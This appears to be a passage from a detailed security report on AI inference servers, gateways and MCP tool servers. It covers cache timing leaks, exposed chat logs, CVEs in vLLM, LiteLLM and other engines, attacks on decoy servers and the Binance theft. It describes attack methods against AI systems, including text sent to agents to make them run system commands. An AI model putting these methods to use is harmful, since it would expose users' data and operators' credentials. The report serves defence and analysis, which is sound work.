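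Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 1,361-fold delay, but the two medians give a ratio of about 1,550, and both figures are based on 16 requests. The near-total loss of service is a better measure of the damage. The ratio is large partly because a tiny model on a fast chip answers almost instantly. If a bigger model normally took half a second to begin its reply, an 18.8-second wait would hold up its users just as much but would be a 38-fold delay.

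GRIEF took about two minutes to find a combination of valid requests that crashed an SGLang server. The crash came some time after those requests, and the log entries just before it were mostly normal, so an engineer reading the log afterwards would have found little evidence of the cause.

### How much does the test resemble a commercial service?

All of these experiments ran on servers that the researchers controlled, mostly with one graphics chip and a very small model. The small model weakens the findings only somewhat, because the faults lie in how the engine handles memory and scheduling, and the light load makes it unlikely that the server was overwhelmed. Companies also use vLLM and SGLang in practice.

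A large commercial service, however, spreads requests over many servers, limits how much each customer can send, and may run an engine that its staff have heavily modified. An attacker's requests would have to reach the same server as a victim's, and the attacker could not choose the victim. Someone would also probably notice a server that had produced almost nothing for 47 minutes. Zhao and colleagues accept that the severity of these faults depends on such arrangements, and they did not test any hosted service.

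Corrupted answers are more worrying than slowdowns because rate limits offer little protection if a single request can corrupt the reply to another in the same batch, and ordinary monitoring would show a healthy server. A company that runs an engine only for its own staff is also at risk, since a payroll clerk's request may share a batch with any other employee's. It is not known how often this corruption would happen by chance in normal traffic. Ordinary requests in the mathematics tests did not corrupt others in their batch, which suggests that it is uncommon, but those tests covered only a small range of conditions.

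### Audits of shared prompt caches

A cache can leak information even if it never returns the wrong data. A prompt gets a faster reply if its opening is already in the cache, so when all customers share one cache, reply times hint at what others have recently sent. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial services leaked information this way.

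They compared response times for prompts that a cache might recognise with times for random prompts it could not have seen. Without a cache, both sets of times should have followed the same distribution. The team concluded that a service had a cache only if a difference at least as large as the one they measured would have occurred by chance less than once in a hundred million tests. They then repeated the comparison between colleagues in one organisation and between unconnected customers.

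In September and October 2024, the audit found caching at 8 of 17 providers, and at seven of these, unconnected customers shared a cache. OpenAI was one of the seven because its customers shared a cache for a model that turns text into numbers for search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, consistent with both companies' documentation. Timing also suggested which type of architecture OpenAI's search model had, which the company had not made public.

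Somebody who already suspects what a prompt says might be able to use this leak to confirm how it begins, but Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt in practice. A guess that was wrong by one token gave no match, and each attempt added the guess to the cache, which spoiled the next measurement. They do not rule out a better method.

The researchers told the providers what they had found in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as correcting their documentation or no longer sharing caches between organisations. OpenAI fixed its search model before the paper came out. These results describe the services as they were two years ago, and providers can change their caching at any time without customers noticing.

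Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user, arguing that this would preserve most of the savings because strangers' prompts seldom begin with the same long text. Prompts within a business are more likely to match. The online shop from earlier is a single user to the model's provider, and all its customers' chats begin with the shop's instructions. A cache for each account would protect the shop from other companies but still let its customers share results. If their prompts contain anything private near the beginning, the shop needs to separate its customers' caches itself, for instance with vLLM's "salt".

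### Logs without locks

A log can hold users' data for years, in plain text and in one place, whereas most caches hold it for minutes or hours. On 29 January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, had left a log database open to the internet without a password. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz's researchers found it within minutes of starting to look. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's services. Visitors had full control of the database, so they could have changed or deleted records as well as read them. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz got in touch. Wiz limited its own searches to avoid intruding further, and nobody has established whether other people had found the database first.

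Wiz argues that "the real dangers often come from basic risks" while attention goes to futuristic ones. Wiz sells protection against basic risks, so it has an interest in saying this, but the DeepSeek case fits its argument because the conversations would have been open to anyone even if the model had behaved perfectly.

Users' data can also leak through a supplier. In November 2025, an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used the website for OpenAI's developer services. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers among the data that may have leaked. Mixpanel noticed the intruder on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI warned users the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. In December it clarified that the breach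 also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site. The intruder got no chats, passwords or keys, so the main danger was convincing fake emails. OpenAI does not explain how the intruder got in, so it is uncertain whether a software flaw was to blame.

Other chat services send their analytics suppliers much more. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbots, including specialised ones for health, law and education. They modified a browser to link each piece of outgoing data to the user action that caused it. Half of the services sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent users' exact prompts. Many also sent email addresses, which would let a tracking company attach a name to a conversation. The operators had installed these trackers themselves, as the operator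 of any shopping site might. If an intruder broke into one of the tracking companies, as someone did at Mixpanel, the stolen data could include users' prompts.

### The largest exposure and the clearest thefts of 2026

The largest case of 2026 is probably Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a researcher known as Harry gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app's developer, Codeway, had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps. The files contained complete chat histories with times and settings, including users' questions about suicide and making drugs.

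Harry reported the flaw to Codeway on 20 January, and according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* the company fixed all its apps within hours. He also tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same mistake in 103. The figures for Chat & Ask AI vary. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, gives 406 million records from more than 18 million users. Its count of records may exceed Hackread's count of messages because a record need not be a message, but that doesn't explain why its user count is lower.

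Smaller exposures followed the same pattern. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) reports that Bondu, a maker of AI toys, left more than 50,000 logs of children's chats on a web portal that anyone with a Gmail account could enter. In October, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported that the AI service 302.ai had left 17.6 million files open, including over 144,000 chat logs. No misuse was confirmed in that case or in Chat & Ask AI's, but someone who copies an open database may leave no trace that the owner can find.

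In November 2026, the security company Dragos published evidence of actual theft. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dragos planted decoys in two million prompts. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026), each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of fake keys to an empty cloud account. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use those keys, so any login attempt with them showed that somebody had read a prompt, and which one.

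At least three inference providers, which run models for others, showed signs of a breach. According to the fuller Chinese edition of the same article, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), all three learned of it only when the researchers told them. At one provider, thieves had taken every request that Dragos sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the keys within hours. Dragos did not name the providers. More may have been stolen, since a thief who copied a prompt but did not use the decoys would have gone undetected.

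OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many such providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had responded to the findings by dropping three providers and notifying all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew the label "zero data retention" from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models), some only as a precaution. The label means that a provider does not routinely store prompts and replies after processing them. OpenRouter says the research showed no breach of its own systems.

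These thefts had far fewer known victims than the Chat & Ask AI exposure of 300 million messages, but they are better evidence of harm. They also show the limits of deleting data to protect users. At two of the breached providers, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention label. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a security comment that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". Either the providers stored the text despite the label, or the thieves read it while the servers were processing it. Deleting logs would help only in the first case.

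### Keeping logs for safety and deleting them for privacy

Chat logs are more revealing than most records of what people do online. Bekos and colleagues point out that search queries are usually short, while people describe their symptoms, legal problems and personal circumstances to chatbots at length, adding detail over many messages. A log of the full prompt also includes any documents and database entries the harness fetched to help the model, so it may contain facts about people who have never used the service. Programmers also paste in passwords and keys, which a thief can use immediately.

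But an operator cannot investigate much without logs. After the leak of March 2023, OpenAI searched its logs to check that messages were visible only to the right users. It combined several sources of data to work out whom to notify, and improved its logging to confirm that the leak had stopped. Without these records, it would have had to warn every subscriber or none. Limits on reading users' conversations also slowed Anthropic's search for its faults in 2025. Logs also help operators catch misuse, because someone planning a crime can split the work into questions that each look innocent, and only the account's history would show how they fit together. These uses all depend on complete logs, and logging software can fail too.

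The conflict is greatest in the most serious conversations. A safety team would want to know if a user was asking about suicide, but that user would also be among the people most hurt if the log leaked. Keeping only harmless messages would not solve the problem, because the operator would lose the messages the safety team wants to see.

Limiting how long data is kept is an obvious compromise, but how much it helps depends on the type of failure. The entries in DeepSeek's open database began on 6 January 2025, about three weeks before Wiz announced its discovery. A rule to delete everything after 30 days would not have removed any of them, whereas a password would have protected them all. Chat & Ask AI stored complete histories, so the same rule might have protected most of its users' old messages. Short limits also make faults harder to diagnose. The earliest of Anthropic's 2025 faults lasted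 about a month, and an operator who deleted logs after a week would have lost the evidence of how such a fault began.

Another compromise is to keep only part of each request, but that part can still be sensitive. On 24 November 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax acknowledged that its security monitor had copied web addresses out of some requests that reached it through other companies. According to the Chinese edition of the anoni.net article, the monitor stored these addresses in a security log and automatically visited some of them. OpenRouter had listed some of the requests as zero-retention. Apart from the visits to the addresses, MiniMax found no sign that prompts or replies had reached outsiders. It switched the monitor off on the routes it had identified and deleted the addresses from the log. Scanning links is a normal security measure, but a private link can be enough to open a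 document, and customers had chosen a setting that they believed would prevent any storage.

Planted decoys avoid some of this conflict because they can reveal a theft without anyone keeping a real user's words. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test its providers continuously, and endpoints that lost the zero-retention label must pass a check before they get it back. Dragos also advises developers to put decoys in their own prompts. But decoys cannot identify a customer who is misusing a model, so an operator that wants to detect misuse across conversations still has to keep some record of those conversations and protect it.

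## How vulnerable are inference servers and gateways to outside attack?

Some flaws let outsiders break into inference servers directly, without waiting for a leak. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported severe flaws of this type in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and several less common engines. Most of the evidence of actual theft comes from gateways and management tools, which hold keys to other systems.

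### Four kinds of flaw

A large engine usually runs as several programs that exchange data, sometimes between machines. The sending program turns the data into a string of bytes, and the receiving program rebuilds it. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, lets the bytes contain instructions that run during the rebuilding. That is acceptable if every message comes from inside the system, but a program that accepts pickle messages from the open network lets strangers run code on its server. In 2024 Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for Meta's models. Meta fixed it by switching to JSON, a format that holds only data. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) lists a critical flaw of the same kind in another engine, LightLLM.

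Models that accept pictures or video need extra software to decode the files. A mistake in that software can make it write outside the memory set aside for it, and an outsider who controls what it writes may be able to take over the server. vLLM had such a flaw, CVE-2026-22778, with a severity score of 9.8. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw combined a memory error in a media library that vLLM relies on with a vLLM error message that revealed a memory address. Operating systems make such memory errors hard to exploit by placing programs at unpredictable addresses, but the revealed address reduced the number of guesses an attacker would need from four billion to about eight. The flaw affects versions from 0.8.3 until it was fixed in 0.14.1. Servers that handle only text should not have been at risk.

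Users of a vision model can often send a link to a picture, which the server then downloads. If the server does not check the link, an outsider may be able to make it fetch an address inside the company's network. This attack, called server-side request forgery, is particularly serious on rented cloud machines, where an internal service supplies credentials for the company's cloud account. LMDeploy, an engine developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory, downloaded pictures without checking whether the address was internal. The Hacker News (2026) reports a severity of 7.5 for this flaw, CVE-2026-33626. It affects versions up to 0.12.2, and version 0.12.3 checks the address first.

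Some services accept requests without a login. MLflow is a platform for managing and deploying models, with more than 60 million downloads a month. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* explains that part of its server's interface required no login by default. That part also had a request-forgery flaw, CVE-2026-64849, with a severity of 9.3. Requiring a login would have kept outsiders from reaching the flaw, though it would not have fixed it. MLflow's developers had added protection against request forgery in version 3.10.0, but attackers could bypass it. According to MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, an outsider could also read an internal service's response to a forged request. The flaw affects all versions before 3.15.0, which fixes it.

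### One unsafe pattern in several engines

After Meta's repair, Oligo searched other engines for the same mistake. It found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and published the findings as ShadowMQ in November 2025. All four engines loaded pickle data received through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, without checking who had sent it. Some developers had copied whole files from a rival project. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang.

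Meta's code may not have been the original, although The Hacker News (2025) calls Meta's flaw the root cause. Oligo found that flaw first, but the copying it documents in detail runs from vLLM to SGLang and then to Modular. The Hacker News also lists two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. A company that immediately repairs only "critical" flaws would have fixed this one right away only under the higher score.

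Projects fixed the flaw at different times. Meta's fix was ready in October 2024. In May 2025, vLLM addressed its version, CVE-2025-30165, by making a newer, safer core the default, and NVIDIA added a check that each message comes from a program holding a secret key. Modular switched to a safer data format in June. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were still incomplete and Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft, had none. It is unclear whether either is still vulnerable a year later.

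These engines contained copies of the unsafe code rather than importing it from one shared library, so repairing one did not repair the others. This helps to explain why vLLM's repair came seven months after Meta's. A shared library would also have let operators use automatic tools to list every program that contained it. Oligo adds that the known flaws in SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had no CVE, so an operator who relied on the CVE catalogue would have had no warning of them.

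### The vLLM ban that needed several repairs

Models published on sites such as Hugging Face may include Python code as well as weights, because a new design can need code that the inference engine lacks. Running a stranger's code is risky, so vLLM has a setting that forbids it. An attacker who can bypass this setting can publish a malicious model and wait for somebody to load it, without needing to reach the server directly.

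Three flaws let vLLM run supplied code even when the operator had forbidden it. NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail* describes one in versions before 0.11.1, in the code that read the settings of one model family. In January 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026) described a broader flaw, which caused vLLM to skip checking the operator's setting during one stage of start-up from version 0.10.1 until 0.14.0. In March, NVD published a third flaw. Two files for particular models had permission to run such code permanently switched on, which overrode the operator's choice until version 0.18.0.

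The March flaw has two catalogue numbers, CVE-2026-27893 and CVE-2026-4944, so a simple count of CVEs would include it twice. Rapid7, a security company, calls it an incomplete fix for the two earlier flaws and rates its severity 8.8. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, it affects only servers that load the NemotronVL or KimiK25 models. Red Hat, which sells products containing vLLM, advises customers to load only models they trust and to block the server's access to unknown repositories. Those measures would have worked against all three flaws, even before anyone had found them.

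In June, NVD added another flaw that could let a malicious model run code. If the operator ran Python in its optimised mode, Python skipped a security check separate from the ban. In October, Ferris (2026) reported in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that outsiders without a login could use up a server's memory through vLLM's support for Nemotron-VL. This flaw, CVE-2026-116177, affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x.

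| Made public | Flaw in vLLM | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Supplied code runs despite the ban, for one model family | 0.11.1 |
| January 2026 | Supplied code runs during start-up despite the ban | 0.14.0 |
| February 2026 | Memory errors in image and video handling | 0.14.1 |
| March 2026 | Two model files override the ban | 0.18.0 |
| June 2026 | A malicious model can run code in one Python mode | 0.22.0 |
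| October 2026 | Outsiders can exhaust the server's memory | 0.25.0 |

An operator who wanted protection from each of these flaws as it became public had to upgrade six times in eleven months. Few operators needed all six upgrades, since most of the flaws require a particular type of model or an unusual setting. Careful operators also have a reason to delay each upgrade, because a new version can change a model's answers and they will want to test the model again.

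Three of the six flaws involve code for the Nemotron family of vision models. Engines compete to support new models quickly, and each model family has its own loading code. A general rule such as the ban protects the server only if all of that code follows it.

Fixes can also take a long time to reach customers who get vLLM inside another product. NVD received the report of the memory flaw on 2 February, and Red Hat was still adding references to its security updates for it on 29 June.

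Many people use and study vLLM, and its developers publish the flaws they find, so its long list of CVEs does not prove that it is less secure than its rivals. An engine with no CVEs may have had fewer people looking for flaws.

### What attackers have taken

The April 2026 attack on LMDeploy has the most precisely recorded timing of these cases, but it had no real victim. In *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), Sysdig, which sells intrusion-detection software, describes running a vulnerable version of LMDeploy on a honeypot, a decoy server meant to attract attacks. Someone tried to exploit the flaw 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub, which hosts the code, published an advisory in its main database. In an eight-minute session, the intruder looked for cloud credentials, internal databases and administrative pages.

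Sysdig could have measured the time to attack from an earlier date, because LMDeploy's developers had posted an advisory on their own project page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig leaves that date out because such pages are hard to search, although an attacker watching the project could have read it. The attacker had no public attack code to copy, but the advisory was detailed enough to work from. LMDeploy is far less popular than vLLM, but its obscurity gave it little protection.

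Attackers began stealing cloud credentials and other secrets through the MLflow flaw within hours of it receiving its CVE number, according to the security company watchTowr, quoted by SecurityWeek. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use. This supports watchTowr's account, which would otherwise rest on the word of a company that sells protection from such attacks. Neither watchTowr nor CISA says how many victims there were.

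LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. In August, Microsoft (2026) described a break-in at an internet-facing LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft thinks the intruder probably combined two flaws. CVE-2026-42271 let a logged-in user run commands through a feature for testing tool connections, and CVE-2026-48710, in a web library called Starlette, could weaken the login check. Together, the flaws could let someone with no account take control of the gateway.

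The intruder's programs collected secrets from the gateway, searching for provider keys, the gateway's master key and its database login. They then copied database records about models and the "virtual keys" that the gateway issues to its users. The intruder also set the server to mine cryptocurrency and left a way to get back in. A thief with a provider key can run models at the owner's expense, and the requests look to the provider like the owner's.

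Microsoft investigated two other break-ins at the same time. In one, an intruder altered RAGFlow, a system that lets models search a company's documents, so that it would copy any provider key staff entered from then on. Microsoft saw no mining in that case, so the keys alone were evidently reason enough for the attack. In the other, an intruder probably bypassed the login to Kestra, which runs automated workflows, then mined cryptocurrency and gathered data. Microsoft sells security products and names none of the victims, but it separates what it observed from what it infers. For example, it has high confidence that the RAGFlow intruder came in through the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw was responsible.

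Cryptocurrency mining seems to be a common use for a compromised gateway. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reports another case, which the security company Darktrace detected on 12 June, on a LiteLLM gateway to Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. The harm from mining is fairly mild, since the owner loses computing time and money, but an intruder who can install a mining program can usually install something worse.

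### A poisoned update

On 15 October, Palmer (2026) reported two more flaws in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823, in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*. Six days later, the project's own release system published version 1.107.0, which contained credential-stealing malware.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces this to May, when the company accidentally published a master key in a public code repository. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, adds that staff noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to enter an internal tool and take control of LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker did not need a flaw in the gateway's code for that first step, and a scan for known CVEs would not have found the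 key.

The poisoned version was available for about two hours. Wiz counted around 49,000 downloads, but the number of victims is probably lower because one company's automated systems can download a package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

Security companies usually tell customers to install updates as soon as possible. Anyone who did so during those two hours installed the malware, while people who waited a day avoided it. Operators therefore have to weigh the risk of a known flaw in the old version against the much smaller chance that the new one contains malware. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, updating quickly is still safer.

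### How long operators have to respond

Attackers are sometimes slow to exploit a known flaw. Ray, a framework that spreads Python and machine-learning work over many machines, had a flaw (CVE-2025-62593, severity 9.4) that could cause developers to lose control of their machines after visiting a malicious web page. The flaw became public in November 2025, and version 2.52.0 fixes it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that CISA confirmed attacks only in August 2026, nine months after the disclosure. CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

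The victims in the Ray case could have updated long before, but MLflow's users had almost no time. CISA gave agencies two weeks to fix MLflow, and attackers had needed only hours, so an agency that met the deadline could still have lost its credentials. It therefore matters a good deal whether the fix comes out before the details of the flaw. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes CVE-2026-137567, a flaw in an optional part of llama.cpp that shares a model's work among several machines. The flaw has a severity of 9.8 and lets outsiders crash a server or run code on it without logging in. The developers released the corrected build, b12658, on 24 November 2026, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw. Anyone still using that component in builds b11450 to b12657 needs to update.

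Sysdig argues that AI is shortening the time before an attack, because a model can turn a detailed advisory into working attack code. This is plausible given how well current models program, but Sysdig does not show that the LMDeploy intruder used AI. Several of the malicious programs Microsoft recovered had tidy structure and explanatory comments, which are common in AI-written code, but Microsoft declined to draw a conclusion from them. Vaguer advisories would slow attackers, but they would also make it harder for operators to judge whether their systems are affected.

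Patches can arrive too late, so defences that limit what an intruder gains are more dependable. Sysdig recommends blocking outgoing connections from inference servers except to the few services they need, such as storage and logging. It also recommends a stricter mode of Amazon's credential service that rejects forged requests of the LMDeploy type. Microsoft advises companies to guard a gateway as closely as their most sensitive store of secrets, keep its management pages off the internet, and give each team its own key with a spending limit. A thief who steals one team's key can then spend only up to that team's limit.

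### Counting exposed servers

Fewer reliable figures exist on how many servers are open to attack. Oligo scanned the internet for the distinctive bytes that ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens, and found thousands of ZeroMQ connections accepting unencrypted traffic from anywhere. Oligo says some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but doesn't say how many. The scan shows that operators do leave internal messaging open to the internet, but it doesn't measure how many inference engines are vulnerable, because ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI and a program can use it without loading pickle data.

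eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports on honeypots that Wiz ran for 90 days to imitate LiteLLM, tool servers and other AI services. They attracted sustained attacks, including attempts to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The results are good evidence that attackers are interested in these services and of what they want. But they can't show how often attacks on real companies succeed, because Wiz chose how to configure the decoys and a real gateway may be better protected.

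Oligo, Sysdig, Wiz and watchTowr all sell protection against the dangers they report, so they have more reason to publish alarming numbers than reassuring ones. Their technical findings are easier to trust than their estimates of scale, because the developers of vLLM and MLflow confirmed the flaws by fixing them, while nobody has independently checked the count of open connections.

### What open software reveals about private stacks

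Almost all of this evidence comes from software that anyone can download and inspect. The leading AI laboratories run a lot of private code, which outsiders cannot search for flaws.

Private serving stacks also contain public parts. According to Oligo, SGLang's project page lists xAI, the developer of Grok, as an adopter, along with NVIDIA, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's cloud. The list does not show which version a company runs, how much the company has changed it, or whether customers' requests reach it. ChatGPT's leak of March 2023 began in an open-source library. Private operators make basic mistakes too. DeepSeek left a log database open, which was as basic an error as any in this record.

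A large laboratory probably has better protection than the average LiteLLM user. It can keep its inference engines on a private network where outsiders cannot send them internal messages, which would block an attack like ShadowMQ. A private network protects less against flaws in image and link handling, because any customer may send images and links, and the gateway will pass them on. An outsider can also use an employee's stolen password to get onto the private network and exploit unprotected internal messaging.

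An AI lab can fix a flaw in its own service without telling anyone, so a short public record is weak evidence of security. The number of flaws found in vLLM can't be used to estimate the number in Anthropic's or OpenAI's code, which different people write and test. The labs' engineers probably make the same kinds of mistakes, since they also work fast and use many of the same languages and libraries, but how often they make them is unknown.

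The record applies most directly to companies that run an open model or a gateway themselves, and smaller inference providers that serve open models to others. Dragos's decoy prompts showed signs of a breach at three such providers in November 2026. How the thieves got in is not public, so it is not yet clear whether they used any of the flaws described here.

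## What goes wrong where models are connected to tools?

A model that can only write text causes harm only through the people who read that text. With tools, a model can also look up a company's records, change them and start programs. A fault in the software between the model and its tools can therefore do damage before anyone reads a reply.

### From the model's request to the tool's answer

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and it has become the usual way to connect models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and carries out requests to use them. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) distinguishes servers on the user's computer, which strangers cannot reach over the network, from servers on the internet, which anyone can use unless the developer adds a login.

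In the parcel example, the harness first requests a list of tools from the shop's MCP server. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts, and the harness adds the list to the prompt. The model's request to look up the order is only text containing the tool's name and the customer's order number. The harness parses this text to extract the name and number, then passes them to the server. The server looks up the order using a database password it stores, and the harness adds the result to the prompt.

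The server should first check who is calling. It then has to check whether this customer may see this order, because the stored password probably gives access to every customer's orders. For that check, the server has to take her identity from her login rather than from an account number in the model's request. Otherwise, a model that made a mistake, or that a customer had tricked, could open somebody else's account. The server also has to check the input itself, because an outsider's text may run as a database command if it is passed on unchecked.

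The harness can add its own checks. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) looks at how developers keep people in control of tool calls. It finds that some applications wait for the user to approve an action, some allow only the tools on a fixed list, and some log what the model did, which helps only after the action has happened.

MCP leaves much of the security to each developer. Padilla notes that the protocol makes OAuth, a standard way to let a program act on a user's behalf, optional and doesn't require a login to see the list of tools. Anyone who finds an unprotected server can list its tools and call them with a simple program, without using a model.

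### Asana's data leak

Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. According to Asana's developer guide, a connected assistant can read a company's data, create tasks and write reports. On 4 June, Asana found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to MCP users in another. Lyons, a reporter for The Register, writes that Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June.

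No outsider had attacked the server, according to UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. The exposure was limited to what each MCP user had permission to see, but that may still have been a lot. If a manager who could open every project had connected an assistant, every project was presumably at risk.

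TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* concludes that Asana's server leaked data for a month. But Asana told customers only that the bug "could have potentially exposed" some information, so it is unclear whether one customer's project ever appeared in another's chat.

Asana's incident report did not describe the coding error. It may have been a missing permission check, or a mix-up of stored results like the one at ChatGPT in 2023. Either way, replacing the model would not have helped. An assistant that received another company's tasks would probably have summarised them as the user's own, because it would have had little evidence that they weren't.

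### Flaws in public MCP servers

Padilla, an independent security researcher, tested live MCP servers in July 2026. He collected possible addresses from eleven sources, including code-hosting sites, directories of MCP servers and internet scans. Over four rounds he confirmed 640 working servers and actively tested 414 of them with a program that looks for ten classes of flaw. He found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. These affected at most 16% of the tested servers, since some servers may have had more than one. Only 19 of the 68 were fully public when he published, so others have limited ability to check the rest.

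Padilla also found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth. Some of these may have required a secret key instead, and a server that offers only public information needs neither. It is more worrying that he found 687 tools that could run system commands without any access control.

Padilla confirmed 464 servers in the third round, and 41.6% of them had disappeared by the fourth, three days later. He takes this as a sign that developers publish servers without a security review. Many of the servers may also have been short-lived experiments that gave access to nothing valuable, in which case their flaws matter less.

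Censys, a company that scans the internet, had detected more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026, and Padilla's sample was about 2% of that number. He could not test servers inside company networks, which may hold more valuable data. According to his review of earlier work, larger studies were less thorough. One team checked the logins of 7,973 live servers without trying their tools, and another analysed 67,057 directory entries without contacting a server.

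Padilla calls some of these weaknesses "native to MCP's design", but most of his confirmed examples are old types of flaw, such as database injection, request forgery and path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder). *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports similar flaws. It narrows 119 CVE records to 24, partly because "MCP" also stands for other things. Most of the 24 have high or critical severity, and most involve command injection, path traversal or remote code execution.

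*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) keeps 35 of 116 CVE entries from a similar search. Adding reports from the projects' own pages brings its total to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. The difference between 24 and 35 may partly reflect different search dates, but it also suggests that these counts depend on who sorts the entries. As its title indicates, the paper proposes putting security guidance into the tool descriptions that models read. This could make a model more careful about what it sends to a tool, but it would not stop an attacker who contacts the server directly.

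### What attackers did to decoys

Attackers directly contact MCP servers, which connect models to tools. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on exposed models and MCP servers between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar traced the sessions to a campaign to sell access to other people's AI services.

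A total like this can include many harmless connection attempts. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* relays results from a decoy MCP server that unnamed researchers left without a login from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 used the protocol correctly and only 24 went on to exploit it. Those 24 ran 628 system commands and looked in the server's store of secrets 248 times. Someone later tried three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models.

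Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes how attackers got into the company's decoys running LiteLLM, a gateway that can connect models to MCP servers as well as to model providers. Attackers exploited CVE-2026-59822, a flaw in the gateway's MCP login. When the gateway could not validate a caller's credentials, it gave the caller unrestricted access to the MCP functions instead of refusing. Attackers also installed cryptocurrency miners through the flaw in LiteLLM's connection-testing feature that Microsoft suspects was used in a real break-in. The gateway failed to check identity in the first case and input in the second, and a better model would not have stopped either attack.

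Wiz also found that attackers sent text to decoys running software for building agents, trying to make the agent run a system command. Some of these sessions ended with a mining program on the machine. Wiz did not capture the text and inferred what had happened from the programs that ran afterwards. The method works only if the agent has a tool for running system commands, which many agents do not need.

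### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of its internal AI tools. Most public information about the theft comes from Binance's own report of 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) follows that report closely.

In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what work he and his colleagues did. In September, a second engineer interviewed for a fake job. He opened the supposed employer's test assignment on his work computer, and it installed malware that Binance's security software missed.

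On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take over the machines of two people who worked on the wallets. One was the engineer from June, whose computer held a token that let its holder start new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, working from the other person's machine, the attackers used the engineer's credentials to start a program that moved the money.

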